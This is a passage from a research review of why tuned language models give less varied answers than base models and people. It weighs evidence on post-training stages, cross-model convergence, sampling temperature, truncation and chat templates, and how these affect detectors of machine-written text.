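Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Output Homogenization is Task Dependent* that the right amount of variety depends on the task. A maths problem with one answer needs no variety in the result, though different methods may help. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about medical and legal questions, where people need consistent answers. West and Potts suggest that models' worse play in mixed-strategy games could be good for safety, because unpredictability is most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive situations. Losing variety can still do harm in poems or car advice. Karouzos and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues for the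 finding that current methods can't preserve variety only where it helps.

The harm also depends on whether a model has lost the ability to give other answers or just doesn't give them by default. Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro for a different answer each time, with the earlier answers still in context. All three then gave answers about as varied as those of the eight people. Telling the models to be original, or rewording the question, helped only a little. The models could evidently still give other answers, but users had to ask for them repeatedly.

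However, a model can give as many different answers as people do without its set of answers resembling theirs. Eight people who answer separately sometimes agree by chance, as when two of them named Mirzakhani, while a model told to avoid its earlier answers should seldom repeat one. Avoiding earlier answers also made the tuned models' number sequences look evenly spread.

Heavier training can damage the ability itself. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. They covered six such disagreements and trained each model separately for each side, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options.

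The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt asked for neither side, though many would still argue for the other side on request. With more training, they increasingly chose the trained side even when told to follow the other. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which option matched the view in the instructions. In a small share, they could identify it but didn't choose it.

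The experiment used a deliberately one-sided training signal, whereas developers train assistants on many goals at once. GPT-4.1 mini had already been tuned, so the results show the effect of further training rather than of all the training that follows a base model. Still, Dierking and colleagues found that a model's default and its ability to follow instructions can change separately. Extra training on identifying which option matched which view restored much of the lost ability, but the models mostly kept their one-sided default.

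## Why do models from different developers give similar answers?

Several studies have found strong cross-model homogeneity, meaning that different models give similar answers to the same prompt. Much of the variety in human answers comes from differences between people. If models differed from each other in the same way, together they could be as varied as a population, and it would matter less that each tuned model repeats itself.

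Suppose that six in ten people always name "dog" as their pet, three always say "cat" and one always says "rabbit". Ten models that split the same way would each be a poor match for the population, with an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.54 from it, but their pooled answers would match it exactly. Ten models that all say "dog" are individually closer, at 0.4, but their pooled answers are still 0.4 away. For any $k$ models,

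$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(h,\ \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i\Big) \le \tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{TV}(h, m_i)$$

Pooling reduces the distance only when the models differ from people in different directions, so that their errors partly cancel.

### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They ran 100 of the requests on more than 70 models and described 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at $T = 1.0$ with top-p at 0.9. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the responses' embedding vectors.

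When plotted in two dimensions, the 25 models' 1,250 responses to "Write a metaphor about time" formed two groups. The larger one centred on "time is a river" and the smaller one on "time is a weaver". Across the 100 requests, the average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. It was 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which is from a Chinese company. This figure is often given as 81%, but it doesn't mean that the responses share 81% of their words.

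Some responses shared wording. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced an identical three-part motto for a self-help page, though both come from the same developer, Alibaba.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar responses to each request came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the responses would come from about 22 models if the choice of model made no difference. Eight is between these, so the models' answers overlap but still differ somewhat from model to model.

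### How similar is 0.8?

A similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to the 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this using responses from 43 of the original models. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The lowest cross-model averages in the Hivemind study are therefore about what we would expect from answers with different ideas.

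Some convergence remains after this correction. In one of the Hivemind tests, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But that test compared responses from the same model, so it is only indirect evidence of agreement between models.

The two clusters are also misleading, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the variation between responses. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each response compared time to. Among 2,150 responses from the 43 models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, so the models agreed on one metaphor even more than the plot suggested. Agreement was unusually strong for time, though, which was among the least varied of twelve topics the researchers tried with newer models.

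People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the Hivemind study includes no human answers to the same requests, so it can't show whether models make this comparison more often than people do.

### Populations of models and people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven tuned models, each from a different developer. In the Alternative Uses Test, respondents list unusual uses of an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten unrelated words. The table shows the average embedding distance between the answers of two different models or two different people.

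| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Alternative Uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' uses for objects scored about as high for originality as people's did, but they were much more alike. Restricting the comparison to one-word answers halved the gap, so sentence structure probably explains part of it. Demanding bold answers and promising $200 for the top score in the system prompt raised the models' distance on Alternative Uses only to 0.576. Wenger and Kenett recruited participants online, and some may have used chatbots, but that would tend to make the human group look less varied than it is.

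In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a single word, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and compared the answers by exact match instead of embeddings. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree answers. In an older study of US students, 31% gave "oak" as their first answer, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of answers is at least 0.64. When asked for any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

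Parikh then gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer, to make the models more comparable with people who answered once. Across the 14 categories with full human data, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of people's. The effective number of different answers per category was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The models' top answer differed from people's in nine of the 14 categories, so the models weren't simply giving the most popular human answer more often than people do.

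The two groups are only loosely comparable. The students listed as many examples as they could, and their answers date from around 2004. Many of the 105 models are successive versions from the same developers. When naming a country, the models also varied more than the students, 66% of whom named the United States, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France and others.

Models can also differ consistently from one another. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studied a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe moves in a simulated race to develop AI. People's rates of unsafe play covered almost the whole range, while each model stayed within a narrow band. GPT-5-nano usually chose safe moves and the Gemini models usually chose unsafe ones. Pooling these models would restore some of the missing variety, but pooling doesn't help when all the models give the same answer.

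### Do base models agree too?

Neither the Hivemind study nor Wenger and Kenett used base models as a control, so their results can't show whether the similarity comes from post-training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested three base models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. Each model wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics.

When Llama was given only the start of a sentence, its metaphors for time varied widely, from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt opened with a chatbot-like phrase, "Sure! Happy to help", Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. The most common metaphors for nostalgia and hope differed across all three models.

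Fortier and colleagues conclude that models learn these preferences in pretraining and that post-training reveals and amplifies them. The experiment shows that a base model can narrow its answers without further training. But the greeting in the prompt mostly appears in chatbot transcripts, and recent pretraining data contain many of those. Base models are trained to predict the text that follows, so a chatbot's greeting should lead them to produce chatbot text. The preferences could therefore have come from earlier tuned models as well as from people.

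Parikh compared base models with their tuned versions on the one-word requests. The table shows how often each gave the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Model | Base version | Final tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 18% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 15% | 40% |

Base models often fail to answer a request, which accounts for some of the rise. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities that the base models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the common favourite first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In Olmo 3.1 32B, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite's average share of the probability among those answers from 44% to 58%. The base model already favoured the answer that other models give, and tuning made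 it choose that answer more often.

### Which causes fit the evidence?

The main possible causes are shared web data, training on other models' outputs, similar preference data and raters' shared tastes. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but mention shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possibilities.

Shared web data is the simplest explanation for what base models have in common. Wenger also favours it, according to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. But word frequency alone can't explain the similar answers. Parikh found that in only 14 of the 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the one used most often in English. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but the models almost never gave it as a vegetable. A better test would count how often each word appears in the web data as an example of a vegetable,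 since a language model learns which words fit a context.

Web data also can't explain differences between models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but Parikh found that v3.2's answers were, on average, about a third as probable as v3-0324's among the other models' answers. The difference must come from later training, which in this case made v3.2 less conventional.

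Training on other models' outputs could make answers more similar in both pretraining, through web pages written by chatbots, and SFT, through data that developers generate with a tuned model. Fortier and colleagues tested how easily SFT can pass on an idea. They fine-tuned the Llama base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The model continued to write about rivers instead. Adding an example of the answer that was already most common for a topic had a far larger effect, raising that answer's share to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic.

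They take this as evidence that SFT amplifies preferences but can't introduce them. In their follow-up, however, the model learned an implausible time metaphor from only five to seven copies, which weakens the claim. A teacher model's favourite phrases could easily occur that often in a commercial dataset. "Serendipity" may be an example. Olmo's 32B base model never chose it in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples, and a simulated random-word tool in the data returns it more than any other word. Later training cut its share to 2%, so SFT data alone don't explain why so many other models choose it.

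A trend toward similarity over time would also fit this explanation, since early chat models had fewer predecessors to learn from. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on Alternative Uses, but only from 0.34 to 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat requests. The study can't separate copying between models from shared data or methods. It also didn't control for length, and Wenger and Kenett had found that wordier answers to the Alternative Uses test look more alike. On one-word answers, Parikh found no general trend once he separated small models from large ones.

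Preference data and raters' taste can affect a model only through post-training. A shared reward can make two models favour the same answer even if their initial preferences differed. Suppose one model is equally likely to compare time to a river or a thief, while another is three times as likely to choose the thief as the river. If both developers' reward models score the river one point higher and both use a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, RLHF trained to its optimum multiplies the river's odds by about 7.4 in each model. The first model then chooses the river 88% of the time and the second 71%.

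Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many responses, and people often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models matched the average human rating less closely when answers were of similar quality, so they may favour one of several equally good answers even when people have no shared preference for it. This would make models from different developers more alike only if their reward models favoured the same answer, which these results don't show and nobody seems to have tested.

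Post-training is therefore a good explanation for why models act so consistently on a shared preference, but a weaker one for where the preference came from. The base-model tests suggest that many shared favourites come from pretraining, although the tests cover only short answers and metaphors.

### When people write more like models

The human text that models are compared with is changing too. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a study by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues of more than 880,000 texts, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to the abstract on The Living Library, when language models polished or rewrote people's texts, they mostly kept the content but reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50%, which is equivalent to reducing the standard deviation by 11 to 29%. Sourati and colleagues also link wider adoption of these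 tools to a decline in linguistic diversity, but this is weaker evidence of cause than the rewriting result because other things about writing may have changed over the same period.

If people write more like models, the measured distance falls although no model has changed. Suppose that a share $q$ of human texts comes to follow a model's distribution $m$ while the rest stay as they were. The new distance is

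$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-q)\,h + q\,m,\ m\big) = (1-q)\,\mathrm{TV}(h, m)$$

If a model's text is at a distance of 0.8 from human text, but the model wrote a quarter of the texts labeled "human", the distance would appear to be only 0.6. The highest AUROC that any detector could reach would drop from 0.98 to 0.92.

New human data are becoming harder to trust. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three of the Hivemind requests, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing models with older text. Wenger and Kenett checked their human results against tests that earlier researchers had run in person, before chatbots were common. But human language also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a model's measured distance from a fixed 2021 sample would include those changes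 too.

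## Could temperature, truncation or prompt format explain the gap?

Most people use tuned models through a chat service, and the company that runs it often sets a low temperature or cuts off unlikely tokens. Either setting moves text away from human writing even without post-training, so comparing a chat service's answers with human text mixes the effects of sampling and training. The prompts also differ, because a tuned model usually gets a request wrapped in special markers, while a base model gets plain text to continue.

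### What a sampler does to a perfect imitator

Suppose a base model has learned the human probabilities exactly, and three tokens are possible at some point in a text, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At $T = 0.6$, the sampler draws them about 61%, 26% and 13% of the time. It is almost impossible to tell the model from a person using one such choice. But with 100 independent choices like this, the best possible classifier could tell them apart about 88% of the time, solely because of the temperature.

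Truncation leaves a different trace, the complete absence of unlikely tokens. Suppose the sampler discards the tokens that make up the least likely 5% of the probability at every step. People still use those tokens at one step in twenty, so a 200-token human text avoids all of them with probability $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, while the model's text always does. A detector with access to the model's probabilities could therefore identify a human text from a single discarded token. If truncation removed just 1% at each step, 13% of human texts would contain no discarded token, and the detector could still identify the other 87% as human.

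Real truncation is usually milder than this, because top-p at 0.95 removes less than 5% of the probability wherever a single token has nearly all of it. Commercial detectors also have no access to the probabilities. In the comparisons by Anand and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, both kinds of model used top-p at 0.95, so truncation can't explain why Pangram and GPTZero caught mostly the tuned text.

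Identical settings can still affect two models differently. Suppose the tuned version of the model above gives the same three tokens 80%, 15% and 5%. The entropy of its choices is 60% of the base model's when both are sampled at $T = 1$, but 29% when both are sampled at $T = 0.6$. Top-p at 0.95 removes the tuned model's rarest option but none of the base model's. The shared setting of $T = 0.6$ in Karouzos and colleagues' Olmo 3 study may therefore have made the loss of variety look larger than it is in the models' own probabilities.

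### What readers and detectors notice

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling as a compromise between full-temperature sampling and always choosing the likeliest continuation. It made text better for readers. But Ippolito and colleagues (2020) found that truncation made generated text easier for classifiers to detect, even though it made it harder for people to detect. This may be because truncation prevents many of the nonsensical sentences that readers notice, but also leaves a shortage of unusual words. A classifier trained on thousands of samples can detect that shortage, even though nobody would notice it in one passage.

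*RAID* (2024), the detection benchmark by Dugan and colleagues that supplied some of the openings for Xu and colleagues' test, deliberately varies these settings. It cites Ippolito and colleagues' finding that always picking the most likely token makes text less varied and easier to detect, while sampling from the full distribution makes it more varied and harder to detect. *RAID* therefore includes one text generated each way for every prompt. It also covers models with and without chat tuning, so researchers can examine tuning and decoding separately.

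For open models, RAID adds two more texts per prompt, generated with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens already in the context less likely to appear again. RAID was the first study to test the penalty's effect on detection, and it found that the penalty made text significantly harder to detect. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 combinations of settings. Changing the repetition penalty alone lowered detectors' AUROC from near-perfect to what the paper calls "null".

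A detector that can't tell machine text from human text has an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC near zero, taken literally, means that the detector rated the machine text as more human in almost every comparison, so reversing its scores would separate the two almost perfectly. The penalised text would then be very far from human writing, in a direction the detector treats as human. This makes sense because people often repeat words, and a strong repetition penalty stops the model from doing so.

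*DetectLLM* (2023) tested several detectors that check how likely each token is, using text from four models. As expected, the simple ones, which use each token's probability or its rank among the alternatives, did better on text sampled with top-k or top-p than on text sampled with temperature alone. They were also better suited to low temperatures. A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the sampling settings, and two groups testing the same model with different settings could reach opposite conclusions.

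### How much variety do base models lose to the sampler?

Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured the sampler's effect in models without post-training. They used OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo, three model families with public training data. They took the first three tokens of paragraphs from each model's training corpus, had the model write the next two, and compared these with the two that followed in the corpus.

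Their measure resembles the Vendi score, but it subtracts the variety that is already present in the openings. If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the tables of similarities between the $n$ openings and between their continuations, the effective number is

$$\exp\!\Big[H\big(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \odot K_Y\big) - H\big(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X\big)\Big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry and $H$ is the entropy of a table's eigenvalues. The researchers don't need several human continuations of the same opening, which a corpus rarely contains. The table shows the results for 20,000 openings.

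| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 339 | 263 | 260 |
| Model, full temperature | 297 | 242 | 239 |
| Model, top-p at 0.9 | 287 | 232 | 230 |
| Model, always the likeliest token | 219 | 176 | 179 |

Always choosing the most likely token removes about a third of the variety. Top-p removes far less, only three or four percentage points more than full-temperature sampling. But these continuations are two tokens long, and the effect would build up over a longer text.

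Even at full temperature, the models' continuations were 8 to 12% less varied than the corpus. A model that matched its training data would show no gap, so these base models are slightly less varied than human text before any tuning. Some of the gap may come from the test, because Wu and Farnia took paragraphs from anywhere in a document but gave each model only the paragraph's opening tokens, as if they began a new text. The sampled OLMo model also has only a billion parameters, and larger models may come closer to human variety.

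### Does the gap disappear at full temperature?

If tuned models lacked variety because of low temperature, sampling them at $T = 1$ would restore it. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF model lost variety even at $T = 1$, but their comparison didn't include a base model. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) does include one, comparing Qwen3-14B-Base with its instruct version. Each model answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, ten times at $T = 1$. Answers that shared enough of their two-word sequences counted as one group.

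The base model's ten answers to each question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the instruct model's fell into 3.58. The instruct model's ten answers all fell into one group for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model. Both models ran in the same compressed format, so compression can't explain the difference.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. This test counts two answers as different even if they make the same point in different words, and the base model's score is so close to the maximum of ten that the test can hardly distinguish varied ideas from varied phrasing. The paper reports that the base model's answers were meaningful on inspection, so they were not random text, but some could still be rewordings of the same ideas.

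*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen models at a range of temperatures. Prompted with a few examples, the models wrote comments on news stories from Reddit. The tuned models' comments had significantly lower semantic entropy, a measure of how much they varied in meaning. Low temperature therefore isn't the cause of the narrowing, though it can add to it.

### Why raising the temperature is a poor remedy

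A user might try to correct a narrowed model by raising the temperature above 1, even though narrowing is a different problem from a low starting temperature. In the pet example, this nearly reproduces the human answers. At a temperature of 3.5, the tuned model's 93.4% for "dog" falls to 60%, with 28% for "cat" and 12% for "rabbit".

But the sampler applies the temperature to every token, including those where only one continuation makes sense. Suppose the model is halfway through a word and gives the correct ending a probability of 99.9%, with the last 0.1% spread evenly over 10,000 wrong tokens. At $T = 1$, it picks a wrong token 0.1% of the time. This rises to 18% at $T = 1.5$ and 99% at $T = 3.5$, so a temperature that restores the variety of pets would also fill the text with misspellings.

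Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, analyse this trade-off with two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's output that is plausible as human text, and recall is the share of human text that the model covers. Temperature never takes a token's probability all the way to zero, so they use versions that compare amounts of probability:

$$\alpha_\lambda = \sum_x \min(\lambda h(x), m(x)), \qquad \beta_\lambda = \sum_x \min\!\Big(h(x), \frac{m(x)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

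At high $\lambda$, $\alpha_\lambda$ measures precision, and at low $\lambda$, $\beta_\lambda$ measures recall. At $\lambda = 1$, both equal one minus the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text. A single distance from human text therefore combines implausible output with missing output, and raising the temperature can reduce missing output while increasing implausible output.

They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, recall falls once the temperature passes some threshold. This happens because only a tiny part of the vocabulary is usable at most points in a text. For programming problems, they estimate that 90% of the probability lies within about 0.03% of the vocabulary. Raising the temperature moves probability from those few tokens to all the others, which reduces the model's excess confidence but also makes good continuations less likely.

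The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In one, tuned Llama 3.1 models attempted 165 competitive programming problems at temperatures from 0.2 to 2. Precision was the share of problems solved in one attempt, and recall was the additional share solved in 100 attempts. Lowering the temperature generally raised precision and always lowered recall. Raising it improved recall little or not at all before recall began to fall. A small OLMo model fine-tuned to write stories showed a similar pattern.

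Part of the trade-off on programming follows from the definition of recall. If a lower temperature helps a model solve more problems at the first attempt while the total after 100 attempts stays the same, recall falls even though the model can still solve every problem it could before. The failure of high temperatures is harder to explain this way, because they usually lower the first-attempt score too.

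This work's temperature sweeps included only models that had been through instruction tuning or other fine-tuning. The results show that raising the temperature is a poor way to increase the variety of such models' output, but not how much of the gap with a base model it closes. They therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one Karouzos and colleagues cite the work for, which is that temperature can't recover variety lost in training.

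*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter instruct model with its base version. On 120 prompts, the instruct model scored 0.97 on a measure of how concentrated its answers were, and the base model scored 0.38. Raising the instruct model's temperature to 1.5 recovered some variety but lowered answer quality by 0.81 points. Voting over several answers sampled at that temperature regained only 0.17 points, which could be chance. The base model's answers were more varied but much worse, and voting over them still gave a lower score than one ordinary answer from the instruct model.

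The quality score measures how useful the answers are, so it is weak evidence about whether raising the temperature made them more human-like. Human answers to the same prompts might also score badly. But the combination of more variety and more errors matches what we would expect from the spelling example.

Sometimes even a high temperature hardly changes the output. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, trained Qwen3-8B further on variants of noughts and crosses. Many positions had several equally good moves, but the standard training data showed only one for each position. The trained model often played that move nearly every time. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 and 1.3 widened the original model's choices but didn't undo the narrowing from the extra training.

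Raising the temperature modestly adds little variety here. If a model gives 99.9% probability to one of four equally good moves and splits the rest evenly among the other three, it still picks that move 99.4% of the time at $T = 1.3$. A temperature high enough to even out the four moves would also make illegal or badly formatted moves common.

Temperature also never changes how a model ranks the options by probability. Suppose that when people write a metaphor for time, 60% choose a thief and 40% a river, while a tuned model gives the thief 20% and the river 80%. No temperature will make the model favor the thief. Even an infinite temperature would only make the two equally likely.

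### Does the chat template cause the collapse?

A chat template wraps a request to a tuned model in fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether the template itself reduces variety. They gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without it, at $T = 1$ and top-p 0.9. The nine tasks covered everyday knowledge, story completion and open requests such as book recommendations.

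Outputs varied more without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story openings, the average embedding distance between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's completions was 0.18 with the template and 0.37 without it. When a model wrote 1,024 random news headlines, the template produced almost only science headlines, while the plain prompt also produced many about sport, health and politics.

Yun and colleagues then removed the template piece by piece. When they replaced its markers with meaningless ones, most of the loss of variety remained. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant gave somewhat more variety, and the bare instruction gave the most. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking for creative answers usually left the model's output less varied with the template than with a plain prompt.

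A tuned model with no template may simply behave less like a tuned model, so these results may not show that format explains much of the gap between base and tuned models. Yun and colleagues' own tests support this reading. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a template, then measured the performance of the original model and of the tuned model with and without the template.

| Test | Original model | Tuned, with template | Tuned, plain prompt |
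|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 26.2% | 39.4% | 23.9% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 18.0% | 30.9% | 16.5% |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 25.6% | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| Pronoun puzzles (WSC273) | 81.7% | 74.0% | 79.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.1% | 48.7% | 48.8% |

On every test except general knowledge, the plain prompt moved the tuned model's score back towards the original model's or past it. Removing the template largely removed both the benefits and the drawbacks of tuning. The template seems to be a cue that the model learned during tuning, so its effect on variety comes from post-training.

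Another of their models supports this interpretation. Yun and colleagues tuned it on the same data but without a template, so a plain instruction matched its training format. On eight of the nine tasks, its output was more varied than that of the model tuned and prompted with the template, and it also gave better answers in a test of response quality. Evidently, a model can be taught to follow requests while losing less variety than it would with the usual template. However, Yun and colleagues didn't measure the original model's variety, so we can't tell from their results how much of the whole gap remains without a template.

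A gap remained in experiments that gave base and tuned models the same plain text, including Anand and colleagues' raw-text check. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in how well models predicted people's choices in psychology experiments. Instruct models predicted the choices worse with their chat template than without it, especially in the Qwen3 family. The paper therefore left the template out of its main comparison, and the tuned models still did worse than the base models.

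That comparison involved no sampling, because Binz and colleagues read off the probability each model gave to the person's actual choice. They also checked whether tuned models were merely too confident. If tuning had only raised confidence, as lowering the temperature does, each model's top option would have stayed the same and matched the human choice as often as before. It matched less often, so post-training had changed the order of some options as well as sharpening the probabilities.

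Part of the template's effect in this experiment may come from the material, because chat messages don't usually contain transcripts of someone pressing keys in a laboratory. Removing the template makes the test fairer to the tuned models, but they still do worse than the base models.

Prompts can also narrow a base model's output, as the chatbot-like greeting did in Fortier and colleagues' experiment. Among tuned models, the wording of the prompt can matter more than the temperature. In Murthy and colleagues' regression for their colour task, changing the prompt raised the variety score about three times as much as changing the temperature did (coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093).

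Written-out reasoning is another part of the format that could make answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed it in the Olmo 3 models that normally reason before answering, but variety didn't recover.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test starts with the base and tuned versions of the same model, ideally with every stage in between. A model called "base" may already be tuned. Sha and colleagues, for example, call Qwen3-8B their base model, but it appears to be the released chat model, so their results concern what extra training does to a tuned model.

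The main results should come from sampling at $T = 1$ without truncation, because the outputs follow the model's own probabilities only under those settings. Researchers may also want results at the settings people normally use, since text sampled from a base model at $T = 1$ can contain errors that few users see. Those results describe the model and the sampler together, so readers need to know the settings to interpret them.

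Each model should get the same prompts in more than one format, since no single format is fair to both base and tuned models. The texts should also be of similar length at every temperature. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased variety for every training method tested, but also made responses less concise, by up to 9.8 percentage points on the paper's measure. Detectors do better on longer texts, so a change in temperature could alter a detection rate just by changing the length.

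A temperature sweep would test whether tuning did more than sharpen the model's probabilities. Researchers would measure how far the base and tuned models are from human text at many temperatures, then compare each model's smallest distance. If tuning had only made the model more confident, some higher temperature would bring it as close to human text as the base model gets. The tuned model's smallest distance would stay larger if tuning had changed which answers the model prefers, or if raising the temperature added errors faster than it restored variety.

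The sweep needs answers to the same prompts from many different people who didn't use a chatbot. Matching the amount of human variety isn't enough. Wu and Farnia found that a temperature of about 1.9 could raise a base model's entropy to that of its training data, but the two distributions still differed.

No single study seems to have met all these conditions. Anand and colleagues met several but truncated the models' output. Kirk and colleagues sampled at full temperature but had no comparable set of human summaries.

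## Which stage of post-training causes the change, and how?

Tuned models give less varied answers than their base models even at full temperature, so some part of post-training must remove the variety. Different researchers have blamed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and the reward in RLHF. To separate these effects, researchers need a model family whose developer publishes the versions between the base and final models, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3.

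### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from the same base model. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models learn to answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Six RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

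The 15 tasks ranged from summaries, programming and maths to stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered each prompt 16 times at $T = 0.6$ and top-p 0.95. The researchers discarded any written-out reasoning and measured the mean embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

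| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same sequence of methods but lost variety at different stages. Nearly all of the Think line's loss came at SFT, while DPO accounted for about a third of the Instruct line's. Both ended with roughly a third of the base model's variety. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6 in both lines, although a GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

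Results on single tasks can differ considerably from the averages. On TruthfulQA, SFT removed 8% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line and DPO removed another 48%. On HumanEval, a programming test, SFT removed 73% and DPO only 4%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO added 21% and reinforcement learning then removed 37%.

The 93% for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks, because training that barely alters a model will preserve its variety, and most of these models changed little in other ways too. They solved 50 to 61% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model.

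One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, is a better test. It solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model, and its overall variety on that test rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve a model without reducing its overall variety. However, this model's working programs were less varied than the few that the base model produced (0.071 against 0.123).

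Karouzos and colleagues also suggest that more specific rewards narrow a model more. RL-Zero kept 99% of its variety when trained on following instructions and 88% when trained on code. Much of that difference comes from one code-reasoning test, CRUXEval, on which the instruction-following model's variety doubled. Without that test, their figures give 93% and 89%.

### Two teachers or many

The Think line's SFT responses came from two models, while the Instruct line's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this is why the Think line lost so much more during SFT.

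Their best evidence comes from the Instruct line, which started its SFT from the Think model that had just been through SFT, not from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of its variety. Training on the broader Instruct data then restored some of it, which reduced the drop to 38%. SFT with the same kind of loss function thus reduced variety on one dataset and increased it on the next, so SFT as a method can't be the whole cause.

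The number of teachers is only one possible explanation. The Instruct data also omit written reasoning, include calls to software functions and contain different prompts. Retraining a collapsed model on almost anything new might also make its output somewhat more varied. A direct test would be to train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with responses from two teachers and one with responses from ten.

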